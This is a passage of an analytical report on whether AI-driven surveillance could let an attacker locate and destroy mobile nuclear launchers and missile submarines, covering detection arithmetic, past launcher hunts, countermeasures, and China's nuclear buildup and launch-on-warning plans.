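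The launcher also keeps moving while the weapon is in flight. Fetter and Sankaran put the flight time of long-range ballistic missiles at 20 to 40 minutes, and cruise missiles would take hours to reach targets deep inside Russia or China. The table adds a 30-minute flight to the examples above, for a launcher last seen just before the next look was due.

| Time since last look | Weapon's flight time | Distance driven | Area of the circle |
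|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | none (weapon already overhead) | 5 km | 79 sq km |
| 30 minutes | none (weapon already overhead) | 30 km | 2,830 sq km |
| 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 35 km | 3,850 sq km |
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 km | 11,310 sq km |

More frequent surveillance helps an armed drone already circling overhead far more than it helps a distant missile, because the target can keep moving while the missile is in flight. Cutting the time between looks from 30 minutes to 5 shrinks the area the target could be in by a factor of 36 for the drone, but only by a factor of about 3 for the missile. Faster image analysis has the same limit because it doesn't shorten the flight.

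An attacker using ballistic missiles could try to destroy every place a mobile launcher might have driven to. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take several to a dozen nuclear warheads for each launcher confined to a single road, and at least several dozen if the launcher can choose between roads or drive off them. Against 100 launchers, the higher figure means thousands of warheads, more than the United States has deployed.

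The attacker could instead send the missile new coordinates in flight. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive them, partly because an enemy might interfere with the signal or divert the warhead. Current warheads separate from the missile about ten minutes after launch and cannot maneuver after that. Using tracking data this way would require a new kind of long-range missile, and the opponent would probably notice its development.

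### The price of constant coverage

In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers. Fetter and Sankaran report that the most capable option had 21 satellites and would have cost $66 to $95 billion to build and run for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area at one-meter resolution only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Raising that to 75 percent would have taken 88 satellites, and each additional satellite would have cost about $1 billion.

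Radar satellites have since become far cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE has launched 18 that cost $5 to $10 million each. However, each covers ground at only about a hundredth of the rate of the satellites in the 2007 study. Matching the rate of one of those would take about a hundred small satellites, costing $0.5 to $1 billion, so the price of covering a given area has fallen much less than the price of a satellite. But a hundred small satellites can look at many places at once and pass over each more often. Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

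### Why a disarming strike has to find nearly everything

In a conventional war, destroying half of an enemy's launchers is a success. In a nuclear first strike it could be a catastrophe, because a single surviving missile can destroy a city. Suppose the opponent has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker finds each of them with a probability of 95 percent, independently of the others. Five will survive on average, and the chance of finding all 100 is

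0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6 percent. Even odds of finding them all would require a probability of about 99.3 percent for each launcher. The attacker also has to hit what it finds. If its weapons destroy only 90 percent of the launchers it has found, 14 or 15 survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 falls to about one in six million.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the system finds or misses each launcher independently, which is probably a poor one. The same software would analyze all the images, and launchers of one type look alike, so a mistake about one is likely to recur with others. In the extreme case, the system would still miss five of the 100 launchers on average, but it would have a 95 percent chance of finding them all and a 5 percent chance of finding none.

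A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose that nine times out of ten the system works as intended and finds each launcher with a probability of 99 percent. One time in ten, the opponent has a trick that lowers this probability to 59 percent. The average is again 95 percent, but the chance of finding all 100 launchers is about 33 percent, and about 41 survive if the trick works. Shared successes, such as a stolen dispersal plan that could reveal many launchers at once, have a similar effect. An average detection rate can therefore obscure both a fair chance of complete success and a real chance of disaster, and the attacker may not learn which it faces until after the strike.

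False alarms also make mobile launchers harder to find. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that software that mistakes only 0.01 percent of other vehicles for launchers could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one, which implies roughly a million similar vehicles for each launcher. A second sensor that wrongly confirmed only 1 percent of the false targets would reduce this to about one false target for every real one. Combining sensors is therefore a real strength of AI, as long as the sensors make different mistakes, though a good decoy might fool both.

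### Models of a first strike

The best-known optimistic estimate comes from the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who calculated in 2017 how much of North Korea's road network the United States and its partners could watch. According to the summary of their results in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss 2019), 20 radar satellites could cover at least 90 percent of the roads on as many as 50 passes a day, or one every 29 minutes on average. Four drones outside North Korean airspace and four inside it could watch about 97 percent of the roads continuously.

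Loss objects that Lieber and Press treated every launcher within view of a sensor as identified and ready to be attacked, when someone or something must first recognize it in the data. The result also applies poorly to other countries. China is about 80 times the size of North Korea, and drones would be much less likely to survive over it.

In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, MacDonald simulated different sets of radar satellites, calculated how an attacker's uncertainty about a launcher's position would grow, and planned strikes to cover the places where the launcher could be. Tracking launchers took at least 50 satellites, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. He concluded that the hiding side could defeat such a system with countermeasures that are cheap or already available.

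In a 2023 talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald argued that other researchers implicitly assume that missile crews operate their launchers badly. The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* says a better crew would keep still while in view of a sensor and drive during the gaps. The attacker would then become less certain of the launcher's location with every gap. An average of one pass every 29 minutes is less useful to the attacker if the passes are bunched together and the crew knows when they will occur.

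A large arsenal can make up for some uncertainty about where missiles are. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) questioned whether a proposed American radar system could track China's DF-31 missiles continuously, but concluded that their survival was still not guaranteed because the United States had so many warheads.

In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang modeled attacks on China's whole nuclear force by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. Wu found that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured, and inferred that China sets a very low standard for effective deterrence, so that a chance of retaliation may be enough. If so, surveillance that lowers the number of surviving weapons from ten to five might worry Chinese leaders less than American theory predicts, though the prospect of no surviving weapons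 would still matter a great deal to them.

CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* applied Wu's model to China's forces in 2025 and to a notional force in 2035. Its results differ greatly by type of weapon and level of alert:

| Chinese weapons | Estimated result of an American first strike |
|---|---|
| Silos, 2025 | None expected to survive |
| Silos, 2035 | At most 2 or 3 missiles expected to survive |
| Mobile launchers in peacetime | Very few survive unless China changes how it disperses them |
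| Mobile launchers on high alert, 2030s | At most 22 launchers survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads |

The silo results have little to do with AI, since private researchers found the silos in commercial satellite images. The results follow from assumptions about the accuracy of American warheads and how much blast a silo can withstand, and from the assumption that China does not fire its missiles before the attack lands. The 2035 estimate is harder to interpret because the text describes fully loaded silo fields, while the calculation, according to its note, is based on only half the missiles carrying warheads in peacetime.

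The calculation used detection probabilities for the mobile launchers from Wu's work. The model assumes that in a crisis the launchers drive from their garrisons to underground sites closer to where they would fire, which gives American sensors several chances to spot them. The 2035 estimate also assumes fully equipped brigades and steady improvement in American surveillance.

These assumptions largely explain why CSIS is much more pessimistic about the launchers' survival than MacDonald. He examined crews who keep moving and exploit gaps in coverage, while the CSIS launchers head for prepared sites. China could therefore protect its launchers more by changing how it operates them than a modest improvement in American software would endanger them. Even CSIS considers a real attack very difficult, because the United States would have to keep many of its warheads in reserve against Russia,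 might already have run low on cruise missiles in a war over Taiwan, and could not count on controlling the air over China. Thirty surviving warheads of 425 kilotons each could also devastate American cities.

In peacetime, mobile launchers are mostly parked in garrisons whose locations are known. The blogger pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, considers a strike without warning the most feasible kind for that reason. Such a strike would require very little tracking. AI would matter more in a crisis, after the launchers had dispersed, but their owner would also be most nervous then about anyone looking for them.

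### What happened in real launcher hunts

In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition flew roughly 1,500 air strikes over 43 days against Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. The US Air Force's survey of the war, which Loss quotes, could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any launchers. Most, and perhaps all, of the objects they hit were decoys or ordinary vehicles such as tanker trucks, whose heat and radar signatures looked the same as those of launchers. The Iraqi crews also drove away quickly after firing.

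The coalition forces that hunted Scuds in Iraq in 1991 had neither today's drones nor today's software. The United States prepared much better for the 2003 invasion, when 15 intelligence agencies and military commands mapped likely roads and hiding places in advance. But no Scuds appeared, so the preparations were never tested. CSIS also notes an argument that the 1991 hunt is not a good guide to nuclear war because the intelligence effort and the stakes were too different. A state planning a nuclear first strike would have spent years studying the opponent's launchers.

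Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025 comes closer to that description. Israeli intelligence had penetrated the Iranian military and smuggled attack drones into the country years in advance. According to CSIS, Iran's first two retaliatory waves included 150 ballistic missiles, but later waves included only tens. Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's prewar force, and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles.

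By this count, about 240 launchers survived. The campaign helped Israel greatly by reducing Iran's fire, but a nuclear strike that left two-thirds of the launchers intact would have failed. The attackers also had advantages that no state could expect against Russia or China, above all the ability to fly over much of Iran for days. Israel could watch a site, strike it and come back, while a nuclear attacker would have to hit nearly everything at once. Because spies, drones and air power all contributed, the results don't show how much AI added.

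Iran's launchers came under attack again in the war of 2026. The most useful measure of that campaign is how many launchers could still fire at the end. An attacker's own count of hits is much weaker evidence, as the hundred or so claimed in the 1991 Gulf War showed. A launcher trapped behind a blocked tunnel entrance also differs from a destroyed one, because a crew may be able to dig it out.

### Listening for submarines

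Navies find submarines mainly by sound, which travels much farther in water than light or radio waves do. Passive sonar listens for the noise of pumps, propellers and water flowing past the hull. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo. It can find a quiet submarine, but the pulse also reveals that somebody is searching. Both methods must pick a weak signal out of the noise of ships, waves and animals, and the sound bends as temperature and pressure change with depth.

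AI can help with this sorting by comparing recordings from many sensors, recognizing faint patterns that an operator would miss, and predicting where a submarine is likely to go next. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) mentions Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research effort that gathered ocean data and tried to train software to track better than people do. But software cannot recover a sound that never reached the sensor, and each sensor can detect a quieter submarine only within a smaller area.

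Some missile submarines are much easier to find than others. China's Type 094 submarines are about 100 times noisier than American and Russian ones, according to CSIS, and China keeps only one of its six on patrol at a time. In a crisis, American and allied forces would probably confine them to protected waters near the Chinese coast, from which even their newest missiles cannot reach most of the United States. An attacker might not need AI to neutralize such a small force. The same methods would be much less effective against quiet submarines that patrol the open ocean.

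### Looking for wakes and magnetic fields

Fetter and Sankaran consider it impractical to search for submarines with radar satellites, which some analysts have suggested could detect the waves a submarine raises on the surface. A shallow, fast submarine may raise waves of 10 to 20 cm, which a radar might detect if operators already knew where to point it. But a satellite's resolution is about ten times worse when it scans a large area. A submarine traveling at 5 knots at a depth of 100 meters produces no detectable surface waves, so better image recognition would not help find it in radar images.

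A steel hull also disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. The effect weakens with the cube of the distance, so a detector's range grows only with the cube root of its sensitivity. A conventional magnetometer can detect a well-protected missile submarine at a few hundred meters. A quantum sensor a thousand times as sensitive extends that range only tenfold, to a few kilometers, and the theoretical limit may be about 10 km. Natural variations in the Earth's field are far stronger than the signal such a sensor would have to detect. Software might remove some of that noise, but Fetter and Sankaran doubt it could remove enough for reliable detection.

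The size of the ocean is an even bigger obstacle. American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square km and remain within range of targets in Russia. A sensor with a range of 5 km covers about 79 square km, so watching the whole area continuously would take almost four million of them. Scanning it only once a day would require 10,000 aerial drones or 100,000 underwater drones, operating without a break.

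A more practical approach is to place sensors in straits and other narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, and follow any submarine that passes. Horowitz doubts that underwater drones could do this reliably, because they have little room for batteries and equipment and it is hard to send data through seawater. He thinks batteries and electronics would have to improve before there could be enough sensors to watch even British and Chinese submarines, which have to use known passages. Fetter and Sankaran add that only a nuclear-powered drone could match a missile submarine's speed and endurance.

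### Threatening missile submarines by accident

A navy can endanger an opponent's missile submarines without planning a first strike. The American political scientist Barry Posen made this argument about NATO and the Soviet Union in the 1980s and developed it in his book *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991). In a conventional war, NATO would have wanted to sink Soviet attack submarines before they reached its convoys in the Atlantic. Some of those attack submarines guarded Soviet missile submarines in northern waters. NATO crews hunting there could have sunk missile submarines by mistake or because they were in the way. Soviet leaders might have seen the steady loss of missile submarines as the start of a campaign to remove their ability to retaliate.

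An AI system that reliably distinguished one class of submarine from another would let commanders spare missile submarines. But it would also let them choose to attack those submarines, and the other side could not know which orders the crews had received. Sensors that found more submarines without identifying them well would increase the risk of accidental attacks on missile submarines.

### How the hiding side can respond

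Camouflage and decoys worked in Iraq, and a wealthier state can also jam radars, cover vehicles with radar-absorbing material, send messages by landline, or keep radio transmissions too short to locate. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that generative AI could produce false radio traffic that is hard to tell from real traffic, and that a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of fake transmitters for each real one.

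Disguising mobile missile launchers as ordinary vehicles could be very effective against image recognition, because nothing visible distinguishes them. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile small enough to travel in what looked like a common semi-trailer truck. Hundreds of thousands of such trucks were on Soviet roads, and no satellite image could have shown which ones carried missiles. This sort of disguise would work less well against software that also examines where each truck starts, how it drives and which vehicles follow it.

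The hiding side can also attack the software. "Adversarial examples" are inputs with small changes, which people may not notice, that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Altered stop signs, for example, have fooled software for self-driving cars. An example made for one classifier often works on others, so the hiding side can build an imitation of the searcher's system and practice on that. In 2020 researchers defeated 13 recently proposed defenses, but Fetter and Sankaran note that nobody has found an attack that works against every defense. A pattern painted on a launcher would have to work from many angles and against radar as well as cameras, and its owner could not test it on the system it was meant to fool.

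Both sides suffer from this lack of realistic testing. A state may save its best countermeasures for a war, so the attacker's software will never have trained on them. Fetter and Sankaran give the example of the Patriot missile defense system in 1991. Iraqi missiles broke up as they fell, and the debris acted as decoys, though the Iraqis had not intended this. The Patriot was designed for intact missiles, and engineers had to make 11 software changes before it worked properly. An attacker would have no time to make such corrections during a nuclear first strike.

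A US Air Force experiment showed that target-recognition software can greatly overstate its accuracy. Developers had trained the program on images of a single missile seen at an angle. When testers gave it images of several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 percent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 percent. A commander who saw only the reported rate might have thought that a strike would succeed.

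### Will AI make it impossible to hide?

Bracken writes that mobile targets, including submarines and many missiles, were hard to track reliably until quite recently, and that AI now makes it possible to track and destroy them by combining data from cameras, satellites, drones and hacked phones. The car-insurance comparison and the general trend in sensors support the idea that launchers are becoming easier to find. They do not show that a state could find nearly all of them at the same time, and they are even weaker evidence about submarines.

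Loss was much more skeptical in 2019. Developers have plenty of pictures of trucks but few of real launchers, so a program can achieve high accuracy by almost never reporting a launcher. Adding artificial pictures may make it mistake trucks for launchers. He also argued that software did not understand what a vehicle was for. Some of these objections have weakened because image recognition has improved a great deal and newer models can combine images with other information. Realistic examples are still scarce, especially of launchers whose crews are trying hard to deceive.

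The physical limits will probably last longer, because a better AI model does not make a missile fly faster or a magnetic field carry farther. Pimpale replies that AI could help engineers design and build cheap satellites, better weapons and missile defenses in large numbers, perhaps by the mid-2030s. A state with a clear lead in AI might then adapt faster than its opponent could dig tunnels and build decoys. But even this scenario, which is optimistic about the technology, assumes that some weapons will survive the strike and relies on missile defense, including about 100,000 interceptors in space, to stop them.

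In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation goes further than most skeptics, arguing that AI may help hiders at least as much as searchers. A hider can use the same techniques to learn which signs a surveillance system uses to find weapons, then create those signs in the wrong places. His argument seems most convincing for rich states with many roads, vehicles and engineers. North Korea has far less room to hide its missiles, and a few drones over its territory could make them much easier to find.

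The certainty an attacker needs also depends on its aim. Loss points out that a leader who believes a nuclear attack is imminent may not insist on destroying every missile. If 100 missiles are about to be fired, a strike that destroys 80 could look better than waiting. A system much too unreliable for an unprovoked disarming strike might therefore still be "good enough" to tempt leaders to strike in a severe crisis.

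### Why belief matters before the system works

Horowitz describes three periods in the life of a new military technology. At first, people often expect too much of it and stop checking it for mistakes. After disappointments or accidents, they may trust it too little even though it has improved. With experience, their expectations come closer to what it can do. He considers the first period the most dangerous, because officials might trust an unreliable warning system or take risks in a crisis because they wrongly believe they have a surveillance advantage. His model is theoretical, and he acknowledges that there is too little evidence from nuclear forces to test it.

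Horowitz focuses mainly on the people who use a system, who can learn from its mistakes. Planners in China or North Korea cannot test the system, but they know the United States is spending heavily on AI to find mobile missiles. Loss thinks their beliefs about such a program may matter more than what it can do.

These planners also have reason to be cautious because new missiles, submarines and tunnels take years to build, while better software can spread through an existing satellite network quickly and in secret. If they waited for proof that the opponent could track launchers, they might have no time left to respond. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, warns that states can offset better tracking by building more nuclear weapons, which can lead to arms races. Chinese strategists have already expressed concern that their forces are vulnerable,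 and Ukraine's drone attack on parked Russian bombers in June 2025 gave nuclear-armed states another reason to worry.

Building decoys or quieter submarines makes a nuclear force harder to destroy without threatening anyone, even if the fear of being found turns out to be exaggerated. Other responses are riskier. Horowitz expects states that doubt their ability to retaliate to be more willing to automate parts of their nuclear forces, including early warning, before the technology is reliable. An opponent's surveillance program that causes this doubt can therefore make a nuclear accident more likely, even if it never finds a launcher.

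## How China reads American surveillance and what it has done in response

In November 2026 Chris Buckley, the chief China correspondent of *The New York Times*, reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and found military researchers worried that American AI would make China's nuclear missiles easier to find and destroy. By then China had more than doubled its 2019 arsenal, built about 320 missile silos and started work on a launch-on-warning system. The worry did not necessarily cause the buildup, since China had other reasons to want a larger force and its leaders probably decided how large it would be before most of these studies appeared.

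### What Chinese researchers fear

*China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarizes Buckley's findings, reports that researchers warn AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's nuclear missiles faster. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told Buckley that Beijing sees AI making it much harder for its missiles to survive. Jacob Stokes, of the Center for a New American Security in Washington, said the American lead in advanced chips adds to the worry.

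Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's top academy, wrote that it might become possible for the United States to cut its nuclear decision-making time from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Decision-making is only part of the time a strike takes. Suppose a satellite spots a launcher driving at 60 km/h, and a ballistic missile needs 30 minutes to reach it. If the decision takes 15 to 30 minutes, the launcher can drive 45 to 60 km before the warhead lands. If it takes 90 seconds, the launcher can still drive about 32 km. The faster decision shrinks the area the attacker has to cover to between a quarter and a half of its previous size, but the missile's flight then accounts for nearly all the remaining delay.

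Quick decisions would matter more at the start of a crisis. If Chinese crews began driving their launchers out of garrison, an attacker who could decide within 90 seconds would catch more of the launchers before they got far. But software cannot guarantee that a president would be willing to decide that fast.

Civilian scholars have published similar warnings. *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (Ding and Jiang, 2025), an article on how American military AI affects strategic stability between the two countries, argues that this AI could easily lead to a preemptive nuclear strike. *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响* (Liu and Li, 2024), a study of AI in American military strategy, also argues that AI will weaken nuclear deterrence. But its abstract gives the reason that AI is hard to trace and spreads easily, which has little to do with finding missiles. According to SIPRI (2026), Chinese experts also worry about arms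 races, accountability and nuclear misuse, while China pursues similar capabilities itself. Counting every Chinese author who thinks AI threatens deterrence would therefore overstate how many fear surveillance in particular.

### What the studies reveal about official policy

An article by researchers at a military academy is probably closer to official thinking than one by university scholars, but neither is a statement of policy, and the authors may not know the policy. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* reports that Tong Zhao, an expert on China's nuclear weapons, has written that even senior officials and specialists in China often do not know the country's nuclear strategy. Foreign surveys of this literature, such as the European Leadership Network's *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), also depend on what China lets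 its researchers publish.

Ding and Jiang have reasons to emphasize the threat. They wrote their article as part of a Shanghai research project on AI in the American nuclear forces, and scholars funded to study a danger seldom report that it is small. They also recommend that China greatly improve its own ability to fight with AI. The KGB's London officers had a similar but cruder incentive when Moscow asked them to report signs of war.

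Liu and Li also discuss the strategy documents and programs Washington uses to promote military AI. Such documents describe what the American military hopes to build, but a Chinese reader may think it already has these capabilities.

The studies are still useful evidence that people who train officers and write for officials consider their country's missiles exposed, and that they can say so in print. But the studies do not show that anyone decided to build silos because of this belief, and the timing and design of the weapons are better evidence on that question.

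### More warheads and more silos

*China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026) draws on Chinese-language sources and explains China's nuclear expansion mainly as a response to a new adversary. In the 1980s China could retaliate against Soviet cities, and its leaders thought that was enough. It had almost no means of retaliating against the United States, which was then close to being an ally. After 2011, Chinese leaders began to regard the United States as their chief opponent. They decided the size of the new force during Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015 and 2016.

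China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has an estimated 620 today. Zhang thinks the main motive for the buildup was to ensure that the force could survive American counterforce weapons and get past missile defenses. If Zhang has the dates right, recent writing about AI cannot explain the original decision to expand, though it may have made Chinese leaders more determined to carry it out.

Concern about American technology predates the current interest in AI. Cunningham and Fravel (2015) warned in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* that threats to China's ability to retaliate might push it to enlarge its force or adopt a posture such as launch on warning. China has since moved toward both. The prediction deserves some credit because it came before China built its new missile silos, but a desire for prestige could also explain the larger force.

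Extra warheads help against surveillance because more of them survive an attack. If an attacker can destroy 95 percent of the missiles it faces, a force of 100 has 5 survivors and a force of 200 has 10. Extra warheads also help against missile defenses, since interceptors have more to stop. An outsider therefore can't tell from the size of the arsenal which of these problems China had in mind.

China's warhead storage is more informative. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) believe that China keeps nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers. A government that expected a surprise attack soon would probably not do this, because crews would have to fetch the warheads before they could fire the missiles. Kristensen and colleagues also think Xi's purge of senior officers makes it unlikely that he would hand warheads to the military in normal times.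 For now, Chinese leaders may fear their own generals more than they fear what American surveillance will make possible in ten years.

The silos are the hardest part of the buildup to explain as a response to surveillance. They cannot move, and their locations are public. There are still three ways in which they could make sense for a state that expects its missiles to be found:

- They absorb warheads. If an attacker cannot tell which silos are loaded and assigns two warheads to each, 320 silos use up 640, more than a third of the roughly 1,800 that the United States has deployed.
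- Mobile launchers lose much of their advantage over silos once satellites can track them.
- Silos suit a force that plans to fire before it is hit.

CSIS judged that China's missile silos may make the United States more reluctant to attack first, but that they add little to China's ability to retaliate unless China can launch the missiles before an incoming attack destroys them. The silos' value therefore depends more on early warning than on hiding the missiles.

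### Submarines, tunnels and jammers

China is also building more missile submarines and fitting its existing ones with the JL-3, a longer-range missile. On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile more than 7,200 km into the Pacific. The launch is weak evidence of an effort to spread out and protect China's forces, although Stanciuc mentions it alongside the silos as part of one. Kristensen and colleagues think the missile was a JL-2, an older type that the Pentagon believes China has already replaced on its deployed submarines. The launch tested that missile at its full range for the first time, and China may have meant it as a signal. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) cites the launch as an example of the continuing uncertainty about China's motives.

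The JL-3 missile is stronger evidence that China fears its submarines will be found. Its longer range lets a submarine threaten more targets from waters near the Chinese coast, where American ships and aircraft would have more trouble hunting it. Some American officials told Kristensen and colleagues that Chinese submarines on patrol carry nuclear warheads, but nobody has confirmed this.

On land, China has long hidden missiles and warheads underground. The Washington Times (2026) describes a network of about 3,000 miles of tunnels, which became public knowledge in 2015. It also quotes an American assessment that China's underground sites protect valuable equipment from missiles and conceal military operations. The tunnels show that China wanted to hide its forces from satellites well before the recent advances in AI.

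Tunnels protect missiles less well if an enemy can locate and penetrate them. In June 2025, American B-2 bombers attacked underground nuclear sites in Iran. Shortly afterwards, a Chinese military engineering professor told state television that China needed advanced defenses for its own underground nuclear facilities. Analysts at a US Air Force think tank took this as a sign of wider concern in Chinese defense circles, though that concern was about bombs and bombers at least as much as about satellites.

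In *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the U.S. Department of Defense says China is probably developing jammers specifically for use against synthetic aperture radar, which can image launchers at night and through clouds. These jammers would be China's clearest response to surveillance, since their only use is to block such imaging. But they would hide ships, airfields and conventional missile units as well as nuclear launchers, and the department does not say which of these China mainly wants to protect.

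### Other reasons for the buildup

Cunningham (2023) wrote in *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program* that policymakers and scholars outside China "do not know why" it is modernizing its arsenal so fast. Fear of a disarming strike is one possible explanation, but there are several others, some of which overlap with it.

Zhao stresses political motives, arguing that China built up its arsenal largely because it believed its apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness, and that it wanted to undermine American confidence in the United States' overall dominance. On this view, the impression made by the number of weapons matters much more than a precise calculation of how many would survive a first strike. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) also asked whether China still had only its traditional, limited goal of nuclear stability with the United States.

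Other explanations focus on Taiwan. Defense Priorities' *Raising the minimum* explains the expansion as an attempt to avoid American coercion, especially over the island. The Department of Defense thinks China increasingly wants its nuclear weapons to deter the United States from joining a conventional war at all. Erickson (2025), in *The Pentagon's New China Report*, connects the buildup with "strategic counterbalance", which means offsetting American advantages with nuclear and other strategic weapons. According to the Pentagon, this is one of three capabilities China wants so that it could win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027.

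Hiim, Fravel and Trøan (2023) argue in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* that the conventional and nuclear competition between China and the United States are linked. China has become much stronger in conventional weapons in its own region, and the United States has developed nuclear weapons with lower yields. Chinese strategists therefore have more reason to fear that the United States would use a few small nuclear weapons to avoid defeat in a conventional war. China's conventional success thus makes it feel less safe from nuclear attack, and its nuclear response in turn alarms Washington.

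Hiim and colleagues reached this conclusion from Chinese-language debates about China's security and future nuclear strategy. The dilemma they describe differs from the one surveillance creates, because a limited American strike would not need to find every Chinese launcher. China could therefore have secure missiles and still worry about such a strike. But surveillance would make this fear worse, because China would find it harder to threaten retaliation for a small strike if it thought the United States could follow up with a disarming one.

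The weapons themselves fit some of these motives better than others.

| Possible motive | Evidence that fits | Evidence that fits poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Fear that the United States can find the missiles | Tunnels, radar jammers, longer-range submarine missiles | Silos in plain view, warheads kept in storage |
| Missile defense | More warheads, tests of AI to help missiles evade defenses | Radar jammers, tunnels |
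| Limited nuclear use or a war over Taiwan | Probable work on weapons below 10 kilotons for regional missiles | Silos for intercontinental missiles far from the coast |
| Status and political weight | Visible silos, missile launches into the Pacific | A government that has barely acknowledged the silos |

No single motive explains the whole list, and CSIS also concluded that several factors, often conflicting, shape Chinese nuclear behavior. American surveillance explains how China hides its forces better than it explains how many weapons China has. It explains the silos only if China plans to launch the missiles in them before American warheads arrive.

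### Early warning counterstrike

Early warning counterstrike, the Chinese version of launch on warning, is meant to let China launch its missiles before an incoming strike destroys them. A force that can fire in time depends less on concealment, since the attacker would mostly hit empty silos.

According to the Department of Defense, China launched two more early warning satellites in its Huoyan-1 series in 2024 and early 2025. They probably carry infrared sensors. They sit in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 km up, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and can watch the same region continuously. China's warning satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of its launch and get an alert to a command center in three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then probably confirm the attack while the warheads are still thousands of kilometers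 away.

A rough timetable shows how little time that leaves, assuming a 30-minute flight, warheads traveling at about 7 km per second, and a radar that first detects them 3,000 to 5,000 km away.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | A satellite detects the missile's heat |
| 3 to 4 | The alert reaches a command center |
| 18 to 23 | A radar detects the warheads |
| 30 | The warheads land |

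Chinese leaders have about 26 minutes if they act on the satellite alone, but only 7 to 12 if they wait for the radar. Part of that time must go to sending the order and getting the missiles out of their silos. A missile fired from a submarine closer to China would leave less time. According to Cunningham, members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top leadership, and of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, must agree before China puts nuclear weapons on alert or launches them. Getting two committees to agree within seven minutes at night would be difficult, so leaders have a strong temptation to prepare the decision in advance or to act without waiting for the radar.

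China has practiced parts of the procedure. In December 2024 it fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training center. The Department of Defense took this as a sign that China could launch many silo-based missiles rapidly. The department also thinks China has probably put missiles in more than 100 of the new silos, very likely for this purpose.

It is less clear whether those missiles have warheads. The Department of Defense puts the arsenal in the low 600s, and Kristensen and colleagues can reach that figure only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. They think China has probably produced many of these for missiles it is still deploying. If the warheads are in storage, China has the sensors and the silos but cannot yet carry out the counterstrike on short notice. The system has other weaknesses. CSIS counted only three Chinese warning satellites in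 orbit, and the Department of Defense mentions malfunctioning silo lids, a result of corruption in military procurement. The department says only that China probably made progress toward the capability in 2024 and will keep refining it for the rest of the decade.

In a 2015 white paper on military strategy, the Chinese government gave priority to early warning, command and control, and rapid response so that its nuclear forces would be more likely to survive. Early warning counterstrike is therefore better evidence that China fears a disarming attack than the number of its warheads is. But it protects against only some kinds of attack. Stealth bombers and cruise missiles give off much less heat than ballistic missiles, so a system built around infrared satellites might miss a raid like the one on Iran.

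China says it will never use nuclear weapons first, and it can argue that launching on warning keeps that promise because the attack has already begun. Cunningham and Fravel, however, classed launch on warning as a first-use posture. The distinction matters if the alarm is false, because China would then have started the war while believing it was retaliating.

### AI data fusion and false alarms

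China has the satellites and radars needed for dual phenomenology, the rule that two different kinds of sensor must confirm an attack. Alex Lewis Richter and Makena Tom, writing for the Jamestown Foundation in April 2026, doubt that China has made the rule a priority. They think China probably hopes to control false alarms with better technology rather than with rules that might slow its response.

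Their argument depends on how Chinese researchers want to combine data. Dual phenomenology requires an officer to know which sensor produced each warning. But several research teams connected with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, are working on systems that merge the measurements of many sensors into one result. One team, associated with a missile test complex in Xinjiang, tried to make detection faster and more automatic by merging data this way. Others used neural networks to combine several characteristics of a missile into a single judgment of what it was.

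Merging sensor readings into one score can weaken the rule that two sensors must independently detect an attack. Suppose the software adds points from each sensor and declares an attack at 100. Sunlight on high clouds triggers a false reading from an infrared satellite, which adds 95 points. The radar detects almost nothing and adds 10. The total of 105 makes the software report an attack that the two-sensor rule would have rejected. Better designs would count the empty radar screen as evidence against an attack, and a carefully tested system might make fewer mistakes overall than either sensor. But an officer who sees only the final score cannot tell that the sensors gave conflicting readings. Richter and Tom expect that officers with a few minutes left may rely on a confident combined verdict instead of waiting for two independent ones.

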